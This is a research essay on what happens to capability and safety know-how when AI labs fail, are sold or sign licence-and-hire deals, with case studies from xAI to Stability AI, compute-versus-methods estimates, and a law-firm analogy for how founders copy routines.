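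DoNews reported in May that SpaceX would share the computing power of more than 220,000 AI chips with Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors. That could mean that xAI had more chips than its remaining staff could use well, or just that Anthropic offered a good price.

On balance, xAI looks like a lab that its owner absorbed and restarted, so it shouldn't count as one that collapsed. Zhang put $100 million of his own money into Epochal, which puts him in a very different position from a founder whose employer has run out of cash. Kim's work on employees who start companies after their employer is sold fits this case better than the research on distressed firms.

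### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Three startups that trained their own large models signed licence-and-hire deals between March and August 2024. Each deal moved the startup's leading researchers to a much larger company.

Two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, joined Microsoft in March 2024 with most of Inflection's staff of about 70. Suleyman, who had earlier co-founded DeepMind, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. His division released its own general language model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. That November he set up a team to work towards superintelligence, with Simonyan as chief scientist, the role he had held at Inflection. It is unclear how many of the staff who came with them were still at Microsoft by then.

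Until then Microsoft had relied mainly on OpenAI for its most capable models. The deal made it much more serious about building its own, while Inflection, under a new chief executive, turned to selling AI to businesses. The number of organisations trying to build frontier models therefore barely changed, but the team had more computing power at Microsoft.

The third founder, the investor Reid Hoffman, already sat on Microsoft's board but did not join the company as an employee. In 2025 he co-founded Manas AI, which uses AI to look for new drugs. He had not trained Inflection's models, so Manas probably gained little of the lab's technical know-how.

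Adept, founded in 2022, trained models to operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. In June 2024 its chief executive, David Luan, joined Amazon with four other co-founders and part of the team, and Amazon licensed Adept's technology. Adept said its original plan, which included building its own general models, would have forced it to focus too much on raising money. Luan's group became an Amazon research lab in San Francisco. In March 2025 it released Nova Act, a model that carries out tasks in a web browser, which was close to Adept's original idea but used Amazon's computers. Luan left Amazon in early 2026.

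Two other Adept founders, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, left long before the deal, within about a year of the company's start, and founded Essential AI. Both had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Essential AI trains and publishes general language models, but they are far smaller than frontier models. Parmar later moved to Anthropic. Adept had plenty of money when the two left, so Essential AI counts as a spinout from a healthy lab rather than a failing one.

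Character.AI makes a chatbot that plays invented characters. Noam Shazeer, another of the Transformer's inventors, founded it with Daniel De Freitas in 2021 after both had left Google. Google rehired them in August 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it non-exclusive rights to the startup's technology, according to Quartz (2026). Part of the research team also joined Google, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. About 30 of roughly 130 employees moved. Character.AI kept its users and most of its staff, but it stopped trying to train frontier models and relied more on other developers' models.

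Google made Shazeer co-lead of Gemini, its main family of models. The Standard's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* describes him as a key figure in Gemini's progress towards matching ChatGPT. In June 2026, less than two years after returning to Google, he left for OpenAI. Several other well-known researchers changed labs in the same period, in what Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) calls a flurry of departures.

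By 2026, Shazeer's most valuable knowledge probably came from leading Gemini, and he would have brought it from Google to OpenAI even if Character.AI had never existed. His path therefore doesn't clearly show a failed lab's know-how reaching Google and then OpenAI. The deal returned two people to their former employer, Google, which was already at the frontier, as was OpenAI when he arrived. His moves may have made both companies stronger without adding any new organisation that can train a frontier model.

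After their deals, Shazeer and Luan each stayed less than two years, while Suleyman and Simonyan stayed at least 20 months and were starting a new project. Three deals are too few to tell whether licence-and-hire deals keep people longer than the ordinary sales Kim studied, especially since only the leaders' careers are public.

### Stability AI and Black Forest Labs

Stability AI, a London company, became famous in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone could download and use to turn a written description into a picture. By early 2024 the company was spending far more than it earned and owed large sums to the firms that rented it computers. In March 2024 news broke that Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz, three of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion, had resigned. Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder and chief executive, stepped down the same week.

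On 1 August the three researchers launched Black Forest Labs in Germany with Patrick Esser, another co-creator of Stable Diffusion, and other former Stability staff. Their first model, FLUX.1, generated images from text, as Stable Diffusion did. It used the same general approach as Stable Diffusion 3, which many of them had worked on just before they left. Within two weeks xAI was offering it to Grok users. No other team behind a troubled AI lab's main product has left and released a rival version so soon.

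Some of the new company's knowledge predated Stability. Rombach, Blattmann, Lorenz and Esser had developed latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, as academic researchers in Germany, and had published it before Stability became involved. Stability mainly contributed computing power, and later the chance to train bigger models with a bigger team. The published method was open to everyone, but it did not give other companies a team that had trained several generations of these models together. That team moved to the new company almost intact.

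Stability survived. New investors and managers took over in June 2024, and the company released Stable Diffusion 3.5 that October. Two companies could now train a leading image model instead of one, so capability did spread. It is less clear how much of that spread Stability's money troubles caused. They probably hastened the departures, but researchers with that reputation could also have raised money and left a thriving company.

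Black Forest Labs builds image models, which are narrower than frontier general models and much cheaper to train. The $31 million of funding it announced at launch would not pay for a frontier language model. The case supports the idea that former staff can rebuild a lab's product when they can afford to train it, but it doesn't show that the former staff of a frontier language lab could do the same.

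Other people left Stability for different kinds of work. David Ha, its former head of research, and Ren Ito, a former senior executive, co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo in 2023 with Llion Jones, a co-inventor of the Transformer. Sakana looks for ways to combine and improve existing models rather than trying to train the largest ones. Ed Newton-Rex, who led Stability's audio team, resigned in November 2023 because he objected to training on copyrighted work without permission. He founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies companies whose training data is licensed. Mostaque founded Intelligent Internet, which develops open AI systems. Ha and Newton-Rex left before the crisis became public, much as the most able staff of the failing Swedish firms left before bankruptcy, though Newton-Rex's stated reason was not financial.

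### Light Years Beyond

Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, announced in early 2023 that he would put $50 million of his own money into building a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI. His company, Light Years Beyond, soon merged with OneFlow, a startup that made software for training AI models. In June 2023, Wang withdrew because of ill health, and Meituan bought the company for about $285 million.

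Light Years Beyond held about that much in cash, so Meituan paid almost nothing for the team. The lab had barely started training models, and without Wang the researchers had less reason to stay, so the company had little to sell besides its cash. The low price therefore doesn't show that the team knew nothing of value.

Yuan Jinhui, who had led OneFlow, left with some of his colleagues and founded SiliconFlow in August 2023. SiliconFlow sells software and cloud services for running models that other companies have trained, so it falls into the same group as RadixArk. Much of its know-how came from OneFlow and predates Light Years Beyond. Wang later returned to Meituan to work on AI products. Meituan published a large general-purpose language model, LongCat-Flash, in September 2025, but it is unclear how much the people from Light Years Beyond contributed.

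Meituan hired many other researchers during those two years, which is a long time in this field. If the purchase helped Meituan start developing large models, it spread capability to a new developer. Inflection's staff may have had a similar effect at Microsoft. Google, by contrast, was already a leading developer when it rehired Shazeer.

### Two labs that did not fail

OpenAI came close to losing nearly its entire staff in November 2023. On Friday the 17th its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day. By Monday Microsoft had announced that both would join it to lead a new research team. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted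 to remove Altman, also signed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement to bring Altman back.

Microsoft already had broad rights to use OpenAI's technology, so hiring its staff would have had the same effect as a licence-and-hire deal. Had the plan gone ahead, it would have been the largest transfer of capability know-how in the industry's history, made within weeks to a single employer. It would have added few new organisations at first, but it would have made Microsoft a frontier developer and might have ended OpenAI's position as one.

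A signature on a letter is weak evidence of where people would have gone. The threat worked best if everybody signed, and staff had a financial motive to sign, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. Business Insider later reported that many of them had not wanted to work at Microsoft. Google, Anthropic and others would surely have made offers, and some researchers would have founded companies. The letter does show that within a weekend almost the whole team was willing to threaten to move together, at a time when the company was growing fast and had no money troubles.

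Sutskever left OpenAI anyway in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left later that year. In February 2025 she announced Thinking Machines Lab, which had hired 20 former OpenAI employees, along with people from Meta, DeepMind, Mistral and Character.AI, according to Sherwood News. Both founders left a healthy lab to start companies that would pursue their own AI research and models.

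Thinking Machines has lost four of its six co-founders while still in business. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Lilian Weng left in the summer of 2026. Axios reported that she said being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Within days, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI. None of the four left to start a company, and as far as is known, all of them joined established developers.

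The sale to SpaceX may not explain all of the xAI departures, because a lab can lose most of its founders in a year without being sold or running out of money. Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion in 2025, and it was hiring xAI's staff in 2026 even as its own founders left. Four of xAI's co-founders had already left before SpaceX bought the company, and some of the others would presumably have left without the sale.

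### The people nobody follows

The evidence in every case so far is mainly about people who were already known. Journalists report when a co-founder resigns and again when that person raises money, but they seldom report when an engineer leaves a failing lab for a bank, a chip design company or a university.

This distorts the share of people who seem to found companies. At xAI:

Of the 11 co-founders, 4 (36 per cent) have started companies. If we also count 50 Grok staff who left after the sale, and assume that none of them has founded anything, the share falls to 4 out of 61, or about 7 per cent.

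The supposition may be wrong, since some of those 50 could be building companies they haven't announced. It also leaves out people who left before the sale. Zelikman, Sheng and He were not xAI co-founders, and they became visible only after they had founded companies. For each of them, dozens of former colleagues may have joined existing firms unnoticed, and adding the three to the count without those colleagues would make the error worse.

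Ordinary engineers matter for the spread of tacit knowledge. A famous founder may know which strategy a lab chose and why, but an engineer who spent months watching the loss curves is more likely to remember how to recognise a bad batch of training data. News reports don't show how many such engineers go to companies that have never trained a large model.

Researchers could track former staff more completely than news reports do. The studies of inventors in Michigan and of founders in American census records used patents and pay records to follow thousands of people who were not famous. Researchers could do something similar for AI using professional networking sites and the contributor lists that some labs publish with their models, though the data would have gaps for people without public profiles and for labs that no longer publish such lists.

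Journalists have covered spinouts by the more visible founders from xAI, Adept, Stability and Light Years Beyond. All of these except Humans& and Essential AI work on narrower models, tools or services. Humans& has the most general aim of the group, and Essential AI's models are small. The cost of computing power is the most likely reason for choosing narrower work, but some of these founders could raise a billion dollars and still chose something other than a frontier model, so they may also have thought that the field already had enough competitors.

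| Lab | How it failed | Founders who started companies | Founders hired by leading labs or large technology companies | Others | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Absorbed by SpaceX, 2026; failure disputed | Zhang, Dai and Kroiss: Epochal (forecasting). Babuschkin: River AI (tools for adapting open models) | Kosic: OpenAI | Szegedy: Math Inc. (computer-checked proofs). Yang: informal adviser. Some Grok staff: Meta and Thinking Machines | Wu, Ba, Pohlen, Nordeen; most of the 50 or more Grok staff |
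| Inflection | Licence-and-hire deal with Microsoft, 2024 | Hoffman: Manas AI (drug discovery) | Suleyman and Simonyan: Microsoft | Most staff: Microsoft | How many of them stayed |
| Adept | Licence-and-hire deal with Amazon, 2024 | Vaswani and Parmar: Essential AI (small general models), before the deal | Luan and four others: Amazon. Parmar: later Anthropic | Part of the team: Amazon | Luan's next company; most other staff |
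| Character.AI | Licence-and-hire deal with Google, 2024 | None known | Shazeer: Google, then OpenAI. De Freitas: Google | About 30 staff: Google | Later moves of the other staff |
| Stability AI | Financial distress, 2024; survived under new management | Mostaque: Intelligent Internet (open AI systems) | None known | Rombach, Blattmann, Lorenz and Esser: Black Forest Labs (image models). Ha and Ito: Sakana AI (combining existing models). Newton-Rex: Fairly Trained (certification) | Most other staff |
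| Light Years Beyond | Sold to Meituan, 2023 | Yuan: SiliconFlow (running others' models) | Wang: Meituan | Remaining staff: Meituan at first | Their later moves |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Has not failed | None known | Tulloch: Meta. Zoph and Metz: OpenAI. Weng: reportedly OpenAI | Murati and Schulman: still there in mid-2026 | Departures among other staff |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Near-failure, reversed within days | None at the time | Altman and Brockman: Microsoft, announced but reversed | More than 700 staff threatened to follow | Where they would really have gone |

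## How far can a new lab get on what its founders know?

Most of the founders who left xAI, Stability AI and other troubled labs chose work that needs less computing power than a frontier model. Whether they had much choice depends on how much of a model's ability comes from the people who train it. That ability has three main sources: the computing power spent on training, methods the whole field shares, and methods only one company knows. Founders who leave a failing lab remember its private methods and know how to apply the shared ones, but they have to pay for new computing power.

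### Measuring the three sources

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much each source contributed to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + company + remainder

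Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The period term captures progress that all developers shared, and the company term captures how much better one developer's models score than their compute and date would predict. The remainder belongs to the individual model. Dividing a company's term by 0.79 converts it into compute. For Microsoft:

10^(1.41 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 61, so a typical small developer would need about 61 times as much compute to match Microsoft's models.

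The same calculation gives 2.3 for DeepSeek. Company effects explained 14 to 18 per cent of the differences in performance, so private methods matter. But founders could not take everything behind those effects with them. Mertens and colleagues include high-quality datasets and "teacher models", whose output a developer uses to train smaller models, among the sources of company effects. Microsoft's small Phi models learned partly from text that larger models had written, and an engineer who left Microsoft would lose access to both the text and the larger models.

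The estimates are least certain for the labs that matter most here. They imply an advantage of about 10 times for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic and 13 for xAI, but the margins of error are so wide that all three could have no advantage.

At the frontier, compute mattered far more than private methods. The best model in the first year of the data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 per cent, and the best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 per cent. In log-odds, the difference breaks down as follows:

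Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company methods 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3. The total is about 2.5.

Extra compute alone would therefore account for the whole improvement. The result for small models is very different. Among the main developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold, and private and shared methods contributed about equally to the saving. On these figures, founders with little money could use their know-how to build an unusually good small model, but that know-how would not get them far towards a frontier one. Black Forest Labs, which built image models, fits this pattern.

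The frontier result is weakened by its reliance on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. If the true figure were a tenth of that estimate, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. Compute remained the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues dropped all models with such estimates, but that also removed several of the leading models. Their study also left out reasoning models, which learn to work through problems at length and have led the field since late 2024.

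### Cheap training runs and expensive research

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer reached nearly the opposite conclusion about recent progress. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, which means getting more ability out of the same compute, has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, according to a Chinese report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding that number.

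A rough calculation shows what this would mean for a new lab. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million.

A company with 30,000 such chips would finish in a little over three months. Few spinouts could afford this, but River AI, which raised $1.1 billion, could.

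However, Kaplan also wrote that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Labs need it to try out ideas, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. This need for compute hinders the spread of capability, whereas his point about algorithms implies that they help it. People who know good methods can take frontier capability to a company with modest resources if those methods make a frontier model cheap to train, but they will fall behind soon after they leave if finding the next methods takes enormous amounts of compute.

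Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model that puts rough numbers on this:

speed of progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose 20 of a lab's 200 researchers found a company with a hundredth of the lab's research compute. They would improve their methods at 0.1^0.55 × 0.01^0.45 ≈ 3.5 per cent of the lab's speed. Even if all 200 joined, they would work at only about 13 per cent of the lab's speed. But if a large company hired the whole team and gave it ten times as much compute as before, the team would improve its methods 2.8 times as fast as it did at the lab. The exponents on staff and compute are one researcher's assumption, not measured values, but the model helps explain why a licence-and-hire deal could make a failed lab's know-how more powerful than a spinout would.

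Kaplan's evidence is newer than that of Mertens and colleagues, and he knows how much compute Anthropic used, which outsiders have to guess. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said people often guess too high. Those overestimates could explain part of the disagreement, as could Mertens and colleagues' exclusion of reasoning models. But Kaplan describes only one company, and he doesn't separate Anthropic's private methods from public ones. Anthropic also wants regulators to rely less on the present compute threshold, and the figures support its case.

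Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also suggest that private methods matter. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, access to internal information, then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies like to keep secrets in any case, but Anthropic evidently thinks competitors could use what its staff know.

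California's and New York's laws on frontier AI use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. Former staff of a leading lab might therefore be able to train a very capable model without coming under those laws. In a short online post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that international agreements that monitor large computing clusters would have the same gap. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so the strongest ones may have taken more than 10^26 operations.

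### How quickly know-how goes out of date

A researcher who leaves a lab stops learning what it discovers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a way to estimate how much this costs. They combined results for 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability and related it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Better methods raise b, so the same compute produces a more capable model. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the models in each family the same way but with different amounts of compute. They put k at 0.168 on average and found that b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 each year.

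For a team that leaves the frontier and never improves its methods:

After six months the team needs about 2.4 times (6^0.5) as much compute as a frontier lab to train an equally good model, and after a year it needs 6 times as much.

The true rate could be very different. The three Llama families give central estimates of about 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used an older estimate of 3 times a year.

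| Yearly gain from better methods | Extra compute after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (*International AI Safety Report*) | 1.7 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues, central estimate) | 2.4 times | 6 times | 36 times |
| 50 times (Ho and colleagues, top of range) | 7 times | 50 times | 2,500 times |

The calculation assumes that the team was level with the frontier when it left and that frontier labs do not increase their own compute. If those labs double their compute within the year, the team will need 12 times, rather than 6 times, what the labs were using when the team left.

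It also assumes that the team learns nothing from anyone else, which is too pessimistic because the founders can read papers and study open models. If half of the progress, measured in logarithms, is public, as it was for the small models that Mertens and colleagues studied, a team that keeps up with the public half would need only about 2.4 times as much compute after a year. This figure combines two studies with different methods, so it is only a rough guide.

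Ho and colleagues also make the doubtful assumption that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a small run only 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Founders who take such a design from a frontier lab to a small company may gain little from it, but it could be very valuable to an established rival that hires them.

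An experiment with small models suggests that much of the progress comes from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times, or a little under twofold a year. This is well below Ho and colleagues' figure, but Patel and Han tested only public methods, in runs of up to 10^19 operations, and left out everything after pretraining. If data matters as much at the frontier, departing staff leave behind some of what is most valuable, because they can't lawfully copy the dataset. They do remember which sources and filters worked, so they should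 be able to build a new dataset faster.

Know-how may now be going out of date faster than these older figures imply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) looked at how well OpenAI's models predict text from the company's own code after pretraining but before any later training. The models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute also reduces this error, so the faster decline doesn't show that methods are improving seven times faster. 机器之心 adds that METR found no comparable acceleration in a broad index of the models' capabilities.

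Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic is already progressing at least twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, a threshold the company set. If methods across the field improved at twice Ho and colleagues' rate, a team whose methods stayed the same would need 6 times as much compute to keep up after six months and 36 times as much after a year. A six-month non-compete would then make a researcher's knowledge as obsolete as a one-year non-compete did before.

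### How GPT-3's abilities spread

OpenAI described GPT-3, a large language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a series of case studies for the research group Rethink Priorities, examines how long this new capability took to reach other organisations.

DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model comparable to GPT-3, by the end of 2020 but did not announce it for another year. The first close copy whose weights outside researchers could obtain was Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier concluded that the main obstacle for organisations that wanted such a model was getting access to compute, followed by a shortage of people with machine-learning and engineering skills. Publicity about GPT-3, donated computing time and free software for training large models sped up the process.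 Most developers adapted the idea to their own research instead of trying to copy GPT-3 exactly.

Meta did not start as soon as the paper came out, so the two-year gap doesn't measure how hard the work was. The final training run took about two months, and hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times. Meta published their logbook, which gave other teams some of the practical knowledge they could otherwise have got only by hiring the engineers.

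People who had worked on GPT-3 could move faster. Several of them left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021, and by that December the company had published research on a language model with 52 billion parameters, about a third the size of GPT-3. Few other start-ups had anything similar at the time. But Anthropic's founders left a healthy company with current knowledge and soon had money for computers, so their example only shows what know-how can do when a lab also has compute.

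A more recent case suggests that a new method can be slow to spread even to a lab with good staff and plenty of compute. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of online comments running from 2024 into late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar amount only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic about a year later.

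METR instead attributes 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI that helps with the research. Tadepalli puts that share below half, because Anthropic would also have increased its research compute. If nostalgebraist is right, though, a top lab needed about a year to get the full benefit of a method that everyone knew was possible. A few people who had already made it work at a rival could have shortened that delay.

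### Papers, open weights and distillation

Published papers and open-weight models reach far more organisations than a few dozen departing researchers could join. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open-weight models come from China and are still some months behind. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage over China is about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months of research. If Chinese developers can stay this close with so much less compute, they must be getting good methods from elsewhere or finding their own, and few of these developers depend on the staff of failed American labs.

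How far open-weight models lag the frontier therefore limits what a departing researcher can add for an organisation that only wants to use a capable model. If open models are six months behind the frontier and a lab is a year behind when it fails, its staff can't give such an organisation a better model than it could download for free. They can still teach a company how to train its first large model, which matters more if the company wants to go beyond open models.

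If the lab was at the frontier, though, its staff know about models that outsiders have not seen. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an unreleased model in November 2026 that scored 186.3 on its internal capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Anthropic's released models had improved by about 1.9 points a month between June and November, so at that rate the unreleased model was between three and four months ahead. A researcher who left then would have known how to build a model that no competitor could yet copy from a released product.

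Distillation also starts from what a developer has made available. It is cheap because another company has already paid to train the stronger model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate because the compute used to distill a model understates what it took to create its abilities. A new lab that relies on distillation can catch up quickly, but then it has to wait for a better model to distill or learn to make progress by itself. The stronger model's developer can also block the lab's account or hide the text in which the model works through a problem.

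Staff can supply knowledge that open-weight models and distillation leave out. An open-weight model usually comes without its training data and with little explanation of what its developer tried and abandoned, and distillation reveals even less about how to train the teacher model. This missing knowledge matters a great deal to a company that wants to build the next frontier model, but little to a bank that wants a chatbot. Staff from a failed frontier lab therefore probably spread capabilities most when they join one of the few organisations with the compute to use what they know. Other organisations may gain more from another open-weight release than from a lab's collapse.

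This comparison changes if the failed lab published many papers or open weights, because its former staff might go to companies that publish nothing.

### AI agents as a substitute for know-how

AI agents can now write much of the code for AI research, so choosing good experiments has become a larger part of a human researcher's contribution. Researchers learn this skill by watching many experiments succeed or fail, so it goes out of date as the field advances. A founder who can run few experiments will struggle to keep it current.

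*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models do this part of the work. It has eight open-ended problems similar to those frontier labs work on. The model designs experiments, reads the results and decides what to try next, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs the experiments. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time on an H100, a common AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, with at least two on each, and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

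The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed about 43 per cent as much experimental compute to reach the same score. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but even the bottom of the range is better than the best expert. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The leading models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have also improved, but without a sudden acceleration.

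A new company can therefore rent a skill that it once could get only by hiring from a leading lab. That should make departing staff less important for the spread of capability. It should also make each departing researcher more productive, because five people with good agents may be able to do the work of a much larger team. Which effect is stronger will depend on what the agents still can't do.

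TasteVal gave the models fixed problems, so it did not test whether they can decide which problems are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and comparing their answers with those of experienced researchers. The model Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for guessing. Proposals for making models more capable may be easier to judge, because a test score often settles whether an idea worked.

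Agents that anyone can rent also lack a lab's unpublished results, unless the developer trained them on those results and lets the agents reveal them. A founder who remembers that a method failed in a large run can tell an agent not to repeat it, which may save more compute than better experimental design would. This advantage lasts only until agents or competitors discover the same result, which will happen sooner as research gets faster.

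A spinout that rents agents still needs compute, because agents use it both to think and to run experiments. A company with more chips can therefore run more agents, so Parrack expects an advantage in compute to increasingly become an advantage in research staff. In Tadepalli's equation, a spinout could use agents to make up for its shortage of researchers, but with a hundredth of the lab's research compute, it would need about 43 times as much research labour to match the lab's speed (100^(0.45 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 43).

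Researchers who resign also lose access to their old employer's unreleased models. At a lab like Anthropic, these can be months ahead of the models they could rent after leaving, so they lose part of what made them productive. The staff of a lab that has closed may lose less. If the lab's models had already fallen behind those on sale, its former staff will have better AI assistance in their next job.

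## Does safety know-how travel as well as capability know-how?

Losing access to an old employer's unreleased models hinders people who build models, but it can end the work of people who test them, because nobody can check a model before its release without access to it. A safety researcher's usefulness therefore depends heavily on what their employer lets them see and decide.

### Methods, skills and routines

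Safety know-how consists of published methods, individual skill and company routines. One published method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones those people prefer. Outsiders can read about such methods even if the lab that developed them fails.

People build up tacit knowledge over years of safety work, and they take it with them when they leave a lab. For example, when a model fails a test of some dangerous ability, an experienced tester can often tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test is flawed.

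Companies use routines to turn safety staff's findings into decisions. These routines include a review that every model must pass before release, authority to halt a training run, early access to unreleased models for safety staff, and standing arrangements with outside testers.

Routines are probably the kind of know-how least likely to survive a lab's failure. Nobody has measured this in AI, so it is an inference from Hoetker and Agarwal's conclusion that much of a disk-drive firm's knowledge lay in how its teams worked together. A release review needs testers, engineers who fix what the testers find, and a manager who agrees to delay the release. Someone who moves to a new company can describe the review but can't bring along the colleagues who used to accept its results.

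Like safety teams, capability teams lose their shared habits when their members scatter. But an engineer who knows how to stabilise a training run can do so at any company with enough chips, and the new employer will welcome it. A safety reviewer who delayed a release at the old lab can delay one at the new lab only if its managers grant that power, and they may lose sales whenever the reviewer uses it.

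### What law firm founders copied

Founders have authority that new employees lack, so they can rebuild their old employer's routines. The best evidence on whether they do comes from law firms. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, traced 513 law firms in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996, including 137 spinouts from other local firms. The yearly closure rate was about twice as high (e^0.72 ≈ 2.1) for spinouts whose parent had failed in the three years before they were founded as for other spinouts. Phillips suggests that their founders brought poor routines, though they may also have brought fewer clients and less money.

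A later study, Phillips's *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (2005), followed 134 spinouts founded after 1962 to examine one internal practice, the promotion of women to partner. For each spinout, Phillips calculated the share of the parent's history in which it had a woman partner, and the share in which it had women associates, the junior lawyers who hope to become partners. Founders were more likely to promote a woman if they came from a firm with a long record of women partners, and less likely if they came from one where women had long been associates but seldom partners. If the parent had never employed a woman in either position, the spinout behaved like a new firm without a parent.

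Founders may copy a practice without noticing its effects. In one of Phillips's examples, a firm offers generous maternity leave but passes over the women who take it. A founder who copies both the leave policy and the firm's way of choosing partners will reproduce that result, perhaps while thinking of the new firm as progressive. An AI founder could copy a lab's safety checklist without giving anyone the power to fail a model.

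Lawyers who had chosen to join firms with women partners were also more likely to promote women later, so some of the resemblance comes from the kind of people each firm attracted. The parent firm's record still mattered after Phillips allowed for this, and it mattered more than whether the founder had worked alongside women partners. This suggests that founders copied the firm's routines and didn't just act on their own experience.

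However, Phillips did not observe the routines themselves, and only 18 of the 134 spinouts had a woman partner by 1996, which is few cases for a statistical model that adjusts for about 30 characteristics at once. The direction of the effect is believable, but its estimated size is implausible. Taken literally, one estimate implies that a spinout whose parent had always had a woman partner would promote one at more than 7,000 times (e^8.9) the rate of a spinout whose parent never had.

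Founders of different ranks copied different things. Former associates reproduced the parent's record on promoting women more closely than former partners did. The associates had seen few other ways to run a firm, and looking like an established one helped them win clients. Partners often left because they disagreed with how the firm worked. A senior partner at Wilson Sonsini, the leading firm in the area, helped found the Venture Law Group partly to change how lawyers shared work and profits. But in the 2002 study, the firms founded by the most senior partners offered the legal services most similar to their parents'. Phillips argues that partners keep the routines that serve their clients and change the internal ones they dislike.

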